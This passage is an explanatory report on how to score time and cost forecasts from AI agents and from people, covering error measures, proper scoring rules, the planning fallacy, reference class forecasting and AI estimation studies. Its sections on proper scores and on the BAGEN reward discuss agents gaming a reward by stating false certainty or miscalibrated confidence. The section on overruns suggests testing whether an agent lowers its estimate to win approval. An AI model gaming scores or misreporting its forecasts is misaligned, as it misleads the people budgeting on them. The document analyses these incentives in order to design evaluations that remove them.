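Absolute errors are hard to compare across different kinds of work. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts how many tokens an agent will use. Its forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, made before each task started, were off by an average of 32,200 tokens on questions about long documents and 8,000 on exam-style questions. But the long-document tasks used an average of 771,200 tokens and the exam questions 50,600, so the errors were 4.2% and 15.8% of average use. These percentages are weighted absolute percentage errors, which divide the average error by the average outcome. Because every error has the same divisor, this measure doesn't favour low guesses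 the way MMRE does.

Neither figure shows whether the forecaster knew anything about the individual tasks. Shepperd and MacDonell's answer is standardised accuracy, which compares a method with random guessing:

standardised accuracy = 1 − (method's mean absolute error / mean absolute error of random guessing)

The random guess for each project is the actual outcome of another project, picked at random from the same data. The evaluator repeats this about 1,000 times and averages the errors. A score of 100% means the estimates are perfect, 0% means they are no better than guessing, and a negative score means they are worse.

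Shepperd and MacDonell tried this on studies that Shepperd had co-written. One, from 2005, compared two estimation methods on 16 projects. Their standardised accuracies were −3% and −17%, so both did worse than random guessing. On the same projects, 5% of the random runs reached a standardised accuracy of 26% or more, so even a score of 20% would not have been convincing evidence that a method was better than guessing.

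Random guessing is a rather weak baseline. Suppose five projects take 10, 20, 30, 40 and 200 days. Random guesses miss by 80 days on average. Guessing the median, 30 days, for every project misses by 42 days on average, which gives a standardised accuracy of 47.5% without using any information that distinguishes one project from another. Shepperd and MacDonell write that repeated random guessing converges on guessing the mean, but guessing the mean here, 60 days, misses by 56 days on average, well below 80. A positive standardised accuracy is therefore a minimum requirement, and even a moderately high one can come from giving every project the same estimate.

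### Errors as multiples

Absolute error gives most of the weight to large jobs. A 10% miss on a 1,000-hour project counts as much as 100 one-hour tasks that each take twice as long as estimated. An evaluator who cares about small and large jobs equally can measure errors as multiples instead. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do this with the deviation factor. For each task, they divide the larger of the estimate and the outcome by the smaller, and then take the geometric mean:

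deviation factor = exp(average of |ln(estimate / outcome)|)

An estimate of 5 hours and one of 20 hours are equally wrong for a 10-hour task, since both are off by a factor of 2. The deviation factor doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low, so scoring also needs the typical ratio, which is the geometric mean of estimate / outcome. A typical ratio of 3 means that estimates tend to be three times the outcome.

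To find out whether an agent's estimates rise in proportion to the actual times, an evaluator can fit a straight line to the logarithms:

ln(estimate) = a + b × ln(outcome)

The slope b is 1 if a task that takes ten times as long gets an estimate about ten times as high, and 0 if estimates don't vary with the outcome. Estimates can be accurate on average and still have a low slope. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, the forecasts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged only 1.16 times its average runtime, but their slope was 0.24 because it forecast about an hour and a half for most tasks.

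Rank correlation measures only whether longer tasks get higher estimates. The evaluator ranks the estimates and the outcomes separately and calculates

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

for n tasks without ties. It is 1 if the order is perfect and about 0 if the estimates are unrelated to the outcomes.

The table applies these measures to four imaginary agents that estimate jobs of 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours.

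| Agent's estimates (hours) | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Deviation factor | Typical ratio | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 60, 120, 240 (always triple) | 75 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5, 10, 20, 40 (always half) | 19 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 28, 28, 28, 28 (always the same) | 22.5 | undefined | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 20, 10, 80, 40 (neighbours swapped) | 25 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

A constant threefold overestimate leaves both the rank correlation and the slope perfect. Anyone who looks only at these two measures would trust the agent that always triples, and would budget 450 hours for 150 hours of work. But this agent is the easiest to correct, since dividing its estimates by 3 makes them exact. The agent that always answers 28 hours has no bias to remove, and its estimates don't help the company decide which job to start first. Three agents that fail in different ways all have a deviation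 factor of 2.

Evaluators need a rule, set in advance, for scoring estimates of zero, because these make the deviation factor infinite. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for forecasts in minutes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered zero for two tasks. An evaluator could ask for forecasts in seconds on short tasks, or count any estimate below half a minute as half a minute.

### Proper scores for quantiles and ranges

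A single number doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. An agent can instead give a range or a full set of probabilities, but it may learn to state more or less confidence than it has if doing so improves its score. A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. Write S(F, y) for the score of forecast F when the outcome is y, with lower scores better. The rule is proper if, for a forecaster who believes G,

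expected S(G, y) ≤ expected S(F, y) for every other forecast F,

where the forecaster calculates both expectations from G. In the terms of Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the rule is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well as G. Readers who compare papers should check the sign. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats lower scores as better, but an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery does the opposite.

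The quantile loss applies this idea to statements such as "there is a 90% chance that the job will take at most 60 hours". For a ceiling q that the outcome should stay below with probability p, the loss is

p × (outcome − q) if the outcome is above q, and (1 − p) × (q − outcome) if it is below.

If a forecaster gives 60 hours as a 90% ceiling, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 points when the job takes 70 hours and 0.1 × 10 = 1 point when it takes 50. Raising the ceiling by one hour adds 0.1 to the loss if the job finishes below it and subtracts 0.9 if the job runs over. These effects balance when the job is nine times as likely to finish below the ceiling as above it, so the forecaster minimizes the expected loss by giving a true 90% ceiling.

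For the median, where p is 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute error. Gneiting shows that the incentive to report an honest median remains if the evaluator first converts the estimates and outcomes to logarithms. The deviation factor therefore creates the same incentive, so an evaluator can use it with absolute error and ask for only one estimate.

A range with a 90% chance of containing the outcome consists of two quantiles, at 5% and 95%, as Gneiting notes in a set of slides. Adding up their quantile losses and multiplying by 20 gives the 90% interval score:

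interval score = width of the range + 20 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside it)

Suppose an agent gives a 90% range of 25 to 50 hours for the reports job, and the job takes 52. The range is 25 hours wide and misses by 2 hours, so the score is 25 + 20 × 2 = 65. A range of 25 to 60 would have scored 35. The miss is multiplied by 20 because each side of a 90% range should miss only one time in 20. For other confidence levels, the multiplier is 2 divided by the total chance of a miss.

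Ouyang and colleagues' results show why width and coverage are misleading on their own. The researchers compared their system's ranges with those that agents gave for their own token use before starting a task. The agents' 90% ranges were narrower, averaging 354,000 tokens against the system's 752,000, but they contained the outcome only 53% of the time, against 82%. The agents' average interval score was worse, at about 3.3 million against 1.5 million. The system had an advantage, because the researchers had calibrated its ranges on separate tasks but not the agents'.

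Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. Suppose an agent gives a range of zero to a billion tokens nine times out of ten, and a range that is far too low the tenth time. It has 90% coverage, but its estimates are useless and its interval score would be terrible.

If an agent gives probabilities for all possible outcomes, an evaluator can use the continuous ranked probability score, which is twice the average quantile loss over all levels from 0% to 100%. For a point estimate, this score equals the absolute error, so the evaluator can compare an agent that gives probabilities with one that gives only a point estimate. If a cost is equally likely to be 100 or 300, an agent that gives those probabilities scores 50, while no point estimate has an expected score below 100. For forecasts of success or failure, the evaluator can use the Brier score, which is also a proper score.

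### A reward that favours overconfident ranges

BAGEN, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, also scores ranges, but not with a proper score. Its researchers record an agent's complete run, then show the agent the run up to each turn and ask for a range for the cost still to come. If the run succeeds and the range contains the actual remaining cost, the reward is

1 − (width of the range / actual remaining cost),

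or zero if this is negative. A range that misses earns zero, however near or far the outcome is.

Suppose the remaining cost is equally likely to be 100 or 300. The honest range is [100, 300], since it contains both possibilities. If the cost turns out to be 100, the width of 200 is twice the cost and the reward is zero. If the cost is 300, the reward is 1 − 200/300 = 1/3. The average reward is 1/6. The range [100, 100] earns 1 if the cost is 100 and 0 if it is 300, for an average of 1/2. An agent can therefore triple its expected reward by claiming to be certain that the cost will be 100, even though it has a 50% chance of being 300.

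The honest range, [100, 300], does much better than [100, 100] under the 90% interval score. It always contains the outcome and scores 200. The range [100, 100] scores 0 half the time and 20 × 200 = 4,000 the other half, for an average of 2,000, which is ten times worse. The honest range remains the better choice until the chance of one of the two costs falls below 5%, which is the right threshold for a 90% range.

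The same problem occurs when there are more than two possible costs. If the remaining cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 300, the range with the highest expected reward is roughly [193, 300], which contains the outcome only 54% of the time and leaves out almost all of the lower half of the possible costs. The interval score is best for [110, 290], which contains the outcome 90% of the time. BAGEN's formula has no confidence level, so it doesn't specify how often a range should contain the outcome.

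Even when models never see the formula, and so have no reason to exploit it, the reward can rank an overconfident model above an honest one. Training a model on this reward would be worse, because it would teach the model to give ranges that are too narrow. The average rewards that Lin and colleagues publish are also hard to interpret. On a puzzle game, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average reward of 0.313, although its ranges contained the actual cost only 8.8% of the time. The formula gives at most 1 for a range that contains the cost, so its average over the same cases could not exceed 0.088. Presumably the published averages include something else, such as credit for correctly declaring a task impossible. The researchers also report how often the ranges contain the cost and how far their midpoints are from it, both of which are more informative.

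### The limit set by chance

Even a perfect forecaster makes errors if identical runs have different results. Suppose runs of the same task take either 5 or 20 minutes, with equal probability. A guess of 10 minutes is off by a factor of 2 every time. A guess of 5 is exact half the time and off by a factor of 4 otherwise, and the geometric mean of 1 and 4 is again 2. For any guess g between 5 and 20, the deviation factor is

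√((g / 5) × (20 / g)) = 2,

and guesses outside that range do worse. A deviation factor of 2 is thus perfect for this task, though it would be poor for one that takes 10 minutes every time.

An evaluator can estimate this limit by running each task several times and measuring how far the runs fall from their own median. Too few runs make the limit look lower than it is. With two runs of the example task, half of the pairs will have equal times, so the estimated limit will be about 1.41 instead of 2. The evaluator can check this estimate by treating one run as the forecast for the other. On average this gives a limit that is too high or correct, and here it gives 2. With only two runs per task, the true limit lies between these two estimates.

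Ouyang and colleagues ran 48 of their tasks 8 or 16 times for each model and each of two software set-ups, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mostly didn't repeat runs, so the deviation factors of 2.6 to 3.8 they found for agents' forecasts combine bad forecasting and chance in unknown proportions.

Chance also lowers the log-log slope of estimate on outcome, even for a perfect forecaster. Suppose short tasks take 1.25 or 5 minutes and long tasks take 20 or 80, each with equal probability. The best forecasts are 2.5 minutes for the short tasks and 40 for the long ones. The slope across the four outcomes is then 0.8, because the forecaster can't know which tasks in each group will take longer. Regressing outcome on estimate instead gives a slope of exactly 1. A slope of 0.8 or 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that an agent's estimates vary too little, unless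 repeated runs show that chance has little effect on the outcomes.

### Simple comparison methods and extreme costs

When a project happens only once, an evaluator can compare the agent's estimates with those of a simple method that is subject to the same uncertainty. A good choice is the historical median, which forecasts each new job using the median outcome of earlier jobs of the same kind. The earlier jobs must not include any from the test, or the simple method will use information that the agent lacks.

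Ouyang and colleagues divide each method's mean absolute error by that of a historical median. This ratio shows how much the method improves on the median, which the raw error alone does not. On one set of coding tasks with GPT-5.4, the historical median was wrong by an average of 179,000 tokens before the start of a task, and the model's own forecasts were wrong by 152,000. Inspecting the task before forecasting therefore reduced the error by only 15%.

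Forecasts that an agent updates during the work need a stronger baseline, because the money already spent helps predict the total. Lin and colleagues use a straight-line projection as the baseline in a simulated warehouse. If an agent has spent $3,000 after 3 of 12 turns, the baseline projects another $9,000 for the remaining 9. The agents' forecasts of warehouse space use often beat the baseline, but the baseline remained competitive for total cost.

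Extreme costs also make estimates hard to score. Suppose 99 tasks cost $1 each and one costs $500 because the agent gets stuck in a loop. An agent that forecasts $1 for every task has a mean absolute error of $4.99, but the error would be zero if the sample had not included the $500 task. The deviation factor is only 1.06, which looks excellent, even though the company expected to pay $100 and has to pay $599.

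Both figures are correct, because the forecasts were very good as medians but poor as means. An evaluator can check means by comparing their total with the total bill. Squared error is the usual score for a mean, but here the single $500 task would determine almost all of it. When one task can cost far more than the rest, an evaluator needs many tasks to score means reliably, and should publish the largest misses individually.

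Confidence intervals help show how much a score depends on a few tasks. An evaluator can compute one by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculating the score. All runs of a task should stay together, because ten runs of one task contain much less information about an agent's general ability than single runs of ten tasks. Even then, one set of projects may be unrepresentative. Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd, in *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, simulated the usual procedure of comparing models on a single sample with a single accuracy measure. They concluded that the procedure was unreliable, which may be why studies kept producing different results about which model was best.

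### Which scores to report

Kitchenham and colleagues argue that no single statistic can describe a set of estimates, and recommend plotting the errors. An evaluator should at least publish every estimate next to its outcome, so that others can calculate whatever they need. For an agent that gives a median and a 90% range for each job, these scores cover the main ways to be wrong:

- The deviation factor, with the typical ratio next to it. The deviation factor favours honest medians and gives small jobs the same weight as large ones, and the ratio shows how much of the error is a constant bias that the company could correct.
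- The mean absolute error divided by that of the historical median on the same jobs. This gives large jobs the weight they have in the budget and shows whether the agent knows more than the company's own records. A value of 1 or more means that the company could ignore the agent's estimates.
- The log-log slope, to catch an agent that gives nearly the same answer for everything. Rank correlation is worth adding if the company mainly wants to know which jobs are the longest.
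- The 90% interval score, with the coverage and the average width. The interval score is the one to use for ranking agents, since it is proper, while the other two show whether a bad score comes from ranges that are too narrow or too wide.
- The total of the forecast means against the total cost, if the company uses the estimates for budgeting.
- The deviation factor that chance alone would produce, from repeated runs of at least some of the tasks.

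MMRE is not on the list. An evaluator may still need it to compare results with older studies that report only MMRE, but should not use it to choose between agents or to train them.

Sometimes a company needs a single score, for example to decide which of two agents will prepare its quotes. The best choice is probably the average quantile loss at 5%, 50% and 95%, divided by the same average for quantiles taken from past jobs. This score covers both the estimate and the range, and an agent can't expect to improve its score by misstating what it believes. The company should announce the formula before it asks for forecasts.

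## How accurately people estimate their projects

An agent's scores should be compared with people's, because an agent whose estimates are off by 40% may still be better than the employee who would otherwise prepare the quote. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) review research on time estimates in their short book *Time Predictions* and put people's average error at 20% to 30%, with wide variation between situations. They found no general tendency to estimate too low across all the tasks and projects they reviewed, but the median overrun was about 20% in software projects of at least 100 hours.

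The difference comes partly from the kind of work. Laboratory tasks are short, and little can go wrong in them. People also estimate cautiously when lateness has unpleasant consequences, such as angry customers waiting for food. A test of an agent on small, tidy tasks should therefore compare the agent with people on similar tasks, not with the record of large software projects.

### Inside and outside views

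Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* and proposed an explanation for it. Someone who estimates a project usually thinks through its steps and particular difficulties, which psychologists now call the inside view. Taking the outside view means ignoring most of these details and basing the estimate on how long such projects usually take.

The inside view tends to produce low estimates because the chance of at least one problem can be high even when each problem is unlikely. A building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. If a project faces ten independent problems, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Estimators often add a margin, but Kahneman and Tversky argue that it is rarely enough because the adjusted figure stays too close to the original. They also say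 that people often underestimate even when they are penalised for it, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation.

People's estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Asking what a new product will cost leads them to add up the costs of its components, while asking by what percentage it will exceed its budget reminds them of other products that went over budget. An evaluator who compares an agent with people should word the question the same way for both.

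### The planning fallacy in experiments

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The students gave a best estimate, a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

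| Estimate | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Share finished in time | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% | 0.73 |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | 0.77 |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% | 0.72 |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. The estimates were still very informative, since students who predicted a later date generally did finish later. The pessimistic estimates were less biased than the best estimates but no more accurate. They missed by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates, because some were much too high.

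A second study covered everyday work that students intended to finish within a week, such as an essay or a bicycle repair. They were 74% confident of finishing their academic projects in the predicted time, but finished only 37% of them on time. Half of the students knew the researchers would check their accuracy, and that half made equally optimistic estimates. This makes it less likely that the optimism came from wanting to impress the researchers.

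Buehler and colleagues had students speak their thoughts aloud while estimating. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the project, 3% were about possible problems and 7% were about past projects. In another experiment, students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer assignment. Some first described how close to the deadline they usually finished. This made little difference: 38% of them finished in the predicted time, compared with 29% of those who hadn't been asked about the past. Another group described their usual finishing times too, but also had to work out when they would finish if this assignment went like earlier ones, and describe how that might happen. Their average prediction was almost exactly right, and 60% finished in the predicted time.

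However, their individual predictions were still off by about 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for students who had received no help. Connecting the past to the present task removed the bias but did not make the estimates more accurate.

People seem to make a different error when they estimate other people's projects. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish, they made more use of that person's past and predicted too late a date. The choice of human comparison therefore matters, because a developer who will do a job and a manager who only commissions it may be wrong in opposite directions.

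### Memory of past tasks

People may also underestimate how long a task will take because they base the estimate on earlier tasks, which they remember as shorter than they were. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) defend this explanation in *The broad applicability of memory bias* against criticism by Griffin and Buehler, two of the researchers behind the student experiments. Roy et al. do not claim that this is the only cause, and it is compatible with people also neglecting the past.

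Some direct evidence supports the memory explanation. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the length of tasks shorter than about 2 minutes and underestimate the length of longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) gave people measured times before asking for predictions, and predictions improved in all three experiments. In one experiment, they told people how long the task had taken others on average.

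The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people ignore the past, they need to be prompted to think about it, but if they misremember it, thinking harder won't help and they need written records. A company can do both by showing the estimator a list of similar jobs with their recorded times. The experiments on memory used tasks of a few minutes, so they are rather weak evidence about projects that last months.

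### The record in software

The software industry has collected more estimates and outcomes than most industries. In 2003, Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed surveys of software projects and found that 60% to 80% of projects overran their planned effort or schedule, by an average of 30% to 40%. The Standish Group reported a much higher average overrun than the other surveys, at 89%. *Time Predictions* gives a median overrun of 20%, which is lower than these averages, as one would expect if a few very large overruns pull up the average.

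In 2011, Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher who studies large projects, and Alexander Budzier published data on 1,471 IT projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by an average of 200%. Those projects alone add about 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. A company could run several projects without trouble and conclude that its estimates were slightly too cautious.

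In 2022, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues examined 5,392 IT projects and found that the overruns followed a power law, in which the chance of an overrun larger than x is proportional to 1/x^α for large x, where α is a constant. If α is 1, an overrun of more than 400% is half as likely as one of more than 200%, and the average doesn't converge, however many projects an analyst collects. For any α of 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and the usual confidence intervals for an average are unreliable. The average from a few dozen human projects is then a poor standard for an agent, and the median is safer.

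**Experts and formal models.** Most companies rely on human judgement. Trendowicz, Münch and Jeffery (2008), in *State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation*, report that 60% to 85% of software projects use nothing but expert estimates. The best-known alternative is COCOMO, a model that Barry Boehm published in 1981. For a small team doing familiar work, its simplest version is

effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05,

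which gives about 146 person-months for a program of 50,000 lines. The formula looks objective, but someone still has to guess the number of lines before anyone has written them.

Jørgensen's 2007 review compared experts with formal models in 16 studies, and the experts were more accurate on average in ten. They did particularly well when the model wasn't adjusted to the company's own data, or when they knew something important that the model left out. In the four studies that combined the two methods, the combination was about as accurate as the better one. The experts had only a small advantage, but it means that beating an unadjusted formal model such as COCOMO would be a weak result for an AI system. A company's own experts, perhaps helped by a model fitted to its past projects, are a more serious comparison.

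**Anchoring.** People's estimates also shift toward numbers that should be irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 2005 experiment by Aranda and Easterbrook, people estimated a software project after reading a manager's guess of either 2 months or 20 months. The manager admitted to having no experience of estimation, but the average estimate in the 20-month group was more than twice that in the 2-month group. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen write that people typically don't notice the effect or deny it, and that warning them beforehand does little good. An evaluator should therefore check whether the people in a comparison knew the client's budget, because if they did and the agent didn't, the agent had the easier task.

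**People tend to give ranges that are too narrow.** In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky summarise, when people give ranges that should contain the answer 98% of the time, the answer typically falls outside more than 25% of the time. The problem gets worse when people know less. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to estimate the distances from New Delhi to Peking and from London to Tel Aviv, which are about the same. Respondents gave wider ranges for New Delhi to Peking, but the answer still fell outside them 28% of the time, compared with 15% for London to Tel Aviv.

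Jørgensen has reported that the ranges software developers are 90% confident in typically contain the actual effort only 60% to 70% of the time. In a later study by the researchers who ran the thesis experiment, only 45% of students finished their own projects by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting.

Weather forecasters are an exception. Their ranges for the next day's temperature contain the outcome about as often as the forecasters expect, which Kahneman and Tversky attribute to making similar forecasts repeatedly and learning the result each time. Few project managers get this practice, but an agent that does hundreds of small jobs a week could, if someone gives it the outcomes.

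### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a way to apply the outside view to a particular project. The procedure that Kahneman and Tversky proposed has five steps:

1. Choose a class of similar cases with known outcomes.
2. Work out the average outcome and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the new case.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, as a correlation between 0 and 1.
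5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + correlation × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when similar books sell 4,000 on average. He believes that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. They convert the 80% into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

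The same formula works for the reports job. If similar database moves took 60 hours on average, an agent estimates 30 hours and the correlation is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 60 + 0.6 × (30 − 60) = 42 hours. Under standard assumptions, including normally distributed outcomes, the range should be √(1 − correlation²) times as wide as the range for the class. That factor is 0.8 here, so an estimator with a fairly good record should give a range only 20% narrower than someone who knows only the class. Project times are usually skewed, so it is better to do these calculations with logarithms.

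Governments mostly use a simpler version based on overruns instead of total costs. Suppose a company finds ten earlier database moves and divides the final cost of each by its estimate, getting 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.5. The inside-view estimate for the reports job is $40,000.

| What the company needs | Multiplier from the ten projects | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A median | 1.25 | $50,000 |
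| A mean, for budgeting many projects | 1.5 | $60,000 |
| A ceiling with an 80% chance of being enough | 1.6 | $64,000 |

The mean depends heavily on the project that cost 3.5 times its estimate. Without it, the forecast would fall from $60,000 to about $51,000.

The outside view was first used in practice in a 2004 review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners expected the line to cost £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. Using past overruns, consultants at Ove Arup calculated an even chance that £357 million would be enough and an 80% chance that £400 million would be. They warned that even these figures were probably too low, because the past overruns came from projects at a later stage of planning. The line opened in 2014, three years late, and cost about £628 million in 2004 prices. One project isn't enough to show that the 80% figure was wrong, but the consultants'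 estimates were at least closer to the final cost than the planners' was.

Choosing the class is the hardest part. Most projects in a broad class may have little in common with the new one, while a narrow class may contain too few to show how badly such projects can go. For the reports job, the company could use its own database moves, moves at other companies or all IT projects, and each might suggest a different overrun. Anyone who wants a particular answer can argue for the class that gives it. Comparing percentage overruns instead of costs helps somewhat, because it makes different kinds of projects easier to combine.

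Many companies also lack the data. Trendowicz and colleagues found that a software organisation can typically base its estimates on no more than ten past projects, and that 20% to 30% of the data in its records is missing. One organisation had data on about 600 projects, but the data was too inconsistent and incomplete to use. Ten projects are too few to reveal rare disasters. If one project in 50 ends in a huge overrun, the chance that a sample of ten includes none of them is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

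A company can reduce arguments over the reference class by fixing the rule for choosing it before anyone makes an estimate. It can test the rule on old projects by forecasting each one from those that finished before it started. An AI system could help by searching thousands of old project descriptions for similar cases, but its choice of class needs the same test.

### Why projects overrun

The planning fallacy is only one possible cause of overruns. Several others can produce the same figures, even if every estimator is honest and unbiased.

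| Explanation | How it produces an overrun | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Estimators sincerely expect too few problems | Private estimates are just as low, even with a reward for accuracy |
| Deliberate understatement | Sponsors give a low figure to win approval | Private estimates are higher than the submitted ones |
| Selection of the lowest bid | The client picks a contractor whose estimate was too low | All bids together are about right, and overruns grow with the number of bidders |
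| Scope growth | The team does more work than the estimate covered | The overrun shrinks after an adjustment for logged changes |

Choosing the lowest estimate can lead to large overruns even when estimates are right on average. Suppose a job will cost $48,000, and each of five contractors is independently and equally likely to estimate $38,000, $48,000 or $58,000. There is an 87% chance that at least one of them estimates $38,000, and the lowest estimate averages about $39,400. A client who always accepts it will see an average overrun of about $8,600 without any optimism or deceit. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that something similar happens without contractors, because people are more likely to start a project if they have underestimated the work.

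Researchers who study public works have bitterly disputed these explanations. In 2002, Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl published a study of 258 transport projects, which cost 28% more than estimated on average. They concluded that lying best explained the underestimates, partly because underestimation had not decreased over 70 years, although honest forecasters should have learned from their mistakes.

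That argument seems weak given the student experiments. Students who finished late tended to blame temporary causes specific to that assignment, so they had no reason to change their next estimate. If planners do the same, they could sincerely repeat the same error for decades.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the study in a 2018 paper. They argued that it had not shown that anyone lied, and that it neglected how a project's scope and design develop after the first budget. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that scope changes are real but are not the root cause of cost overruns. In their view, planners who keep failing to allow for such changes are biased, and the fair baseline for measuring overruns is the budget used in deciding to build.

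The size of an overrun can depend on which estimate it is measured from. Suppose a government approves a road at $100 million, signs a contract for $130 million after the design is complete and ends up paying $136 million. The overrun is 36% measured from the approved cost but only about 5% measured from the contract price. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful for deciding whether to build the road, and the second for judging how well the contractor estimated a defined job.

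Much of the dispute is therefore about what an estimate should include. If the scope of similar road projects usually grows by 20%, a forecast of the final bill should allow for that growth, even though nobody can know in advance what will be added. But records of final costs can't show whether a planner who left the growth out was dishonest, because leaving it out by mistake would have produced the same overrun.

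Sealed estimates, recorded before approval and hidden from the sponsors and the people who do the work, would be better evidence of why projects exceed their estimates. If engineers privately expect a road to cost $130 million and the application lists $100 million, someone has lowered the figure. If they also expect $100 million, optimism or unforeseen changes are more likely to explain an overrun. A company can cheaply run a similar test on an agent by asking for the same estimate in two separate sessions and mentioning in only one that a high figure will lead to rejection.

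### Predicting the effect of a new tool

People can be good at telling which tasks will take longest and still be wrong about how a new tool will change their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest example, a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for that task, and the developers reported the time they spent.

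The developers' forecasts separated long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their correlation with the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and it increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average reduction of 39% and 54 machine learning researchers an average reduction of 38%.

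These results are compatible because being wrong by a constant factor doesn't affect correlation, as with the imaginary agent that always tripled its estimates. If a task takes 60 minutes without AI, the developers would expect it to take about 46 minutes with AI, but it would actually take about 71. Their forecasts for work with AI could therefore all be too low by a factor of about 1.57 and still rank the tasks correctly. The researchers relied on the developers' ability to rank tasks when they adjusted for difficulty. Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw averages, but according to the developers' forecasts, those tasks were slightly harder to begin with, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%.

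People have little chance to correct a mistaken belief about a tool during ordinary work. A developer who uses AI on a task sees how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. After the trial, the developers who took part still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The slowdown result is now dated. It came from developers using early 2025 AI tools on large, complex projects they knew very well. In February 2026, METR wrote that developers were probably getting more of a speedup from AI than they had a year earlier, but it could not say how much more because some developers and tasks were missing from its follow-up study.

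The same problem affects anyone who uses old projects to predict work with a new model. A company may still be able to tell from its 2024 records which jobs are the largest, but not how much faster today's agents will do them. To estimate the speedup, it needs recent outcomes, preferably from similar jobs that it randomly assigns to the old and new ways of working.

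## How accurately AI systems estimate time and cost

A manager can ask an AI system how long a job would take a person or how long it would take the system itself. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 estimated that work would take a skilled professional about four times as long as it would take the model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol estimated about three times as long. The two questions also draw on different knowledge, because a model's training data include a great deal about how long people take but probably very little about a newly built model.

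### Estimates of human work

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates with those of developers on 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects. The developers had estimated how long each ticket would take, then tracked the time it took. The model estimated the hours from only the ticket's title and description.

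| Forecaster | Rank correlation with tracked time | Correlation of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten finished tickets | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The model ranked the tickets almost as well as the developers did. With 1,000 tickets, each rank correlation has an uncertainty of roughly plus or minus 0.05, so a difference of 0.06 is small. The difference on the logarithms is much larger. Based on the squares of those correlations, the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in tracked time and the model's for 21%. Very short and very long tickets affect this measure the most, and the developers apparently did much better on them. Anthropic found that the model tended to overestimate short tickets and underestimate long ones, and that it overestimated more often than the developers did.

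The developers had an advantage, because they knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took. They also recorded the hours themselves, and someone who has estimated four hours may be inclined to record four. But the tickets come from open-source projects, so some of the recorded hours may have been in the model's training data. Giving the model ten examples made little difference.

Anthropic wanted these estimates for tasks that nobody had timed. It had Claude judge 100,000 conversations with users and concluded that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average without AI. The estimates stayed similar when Anthropic described the imagined worker differently, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. But the versions could correlate perfectly even if every estimate were double the true time, so the ticket test is much better evidence of accuracy.

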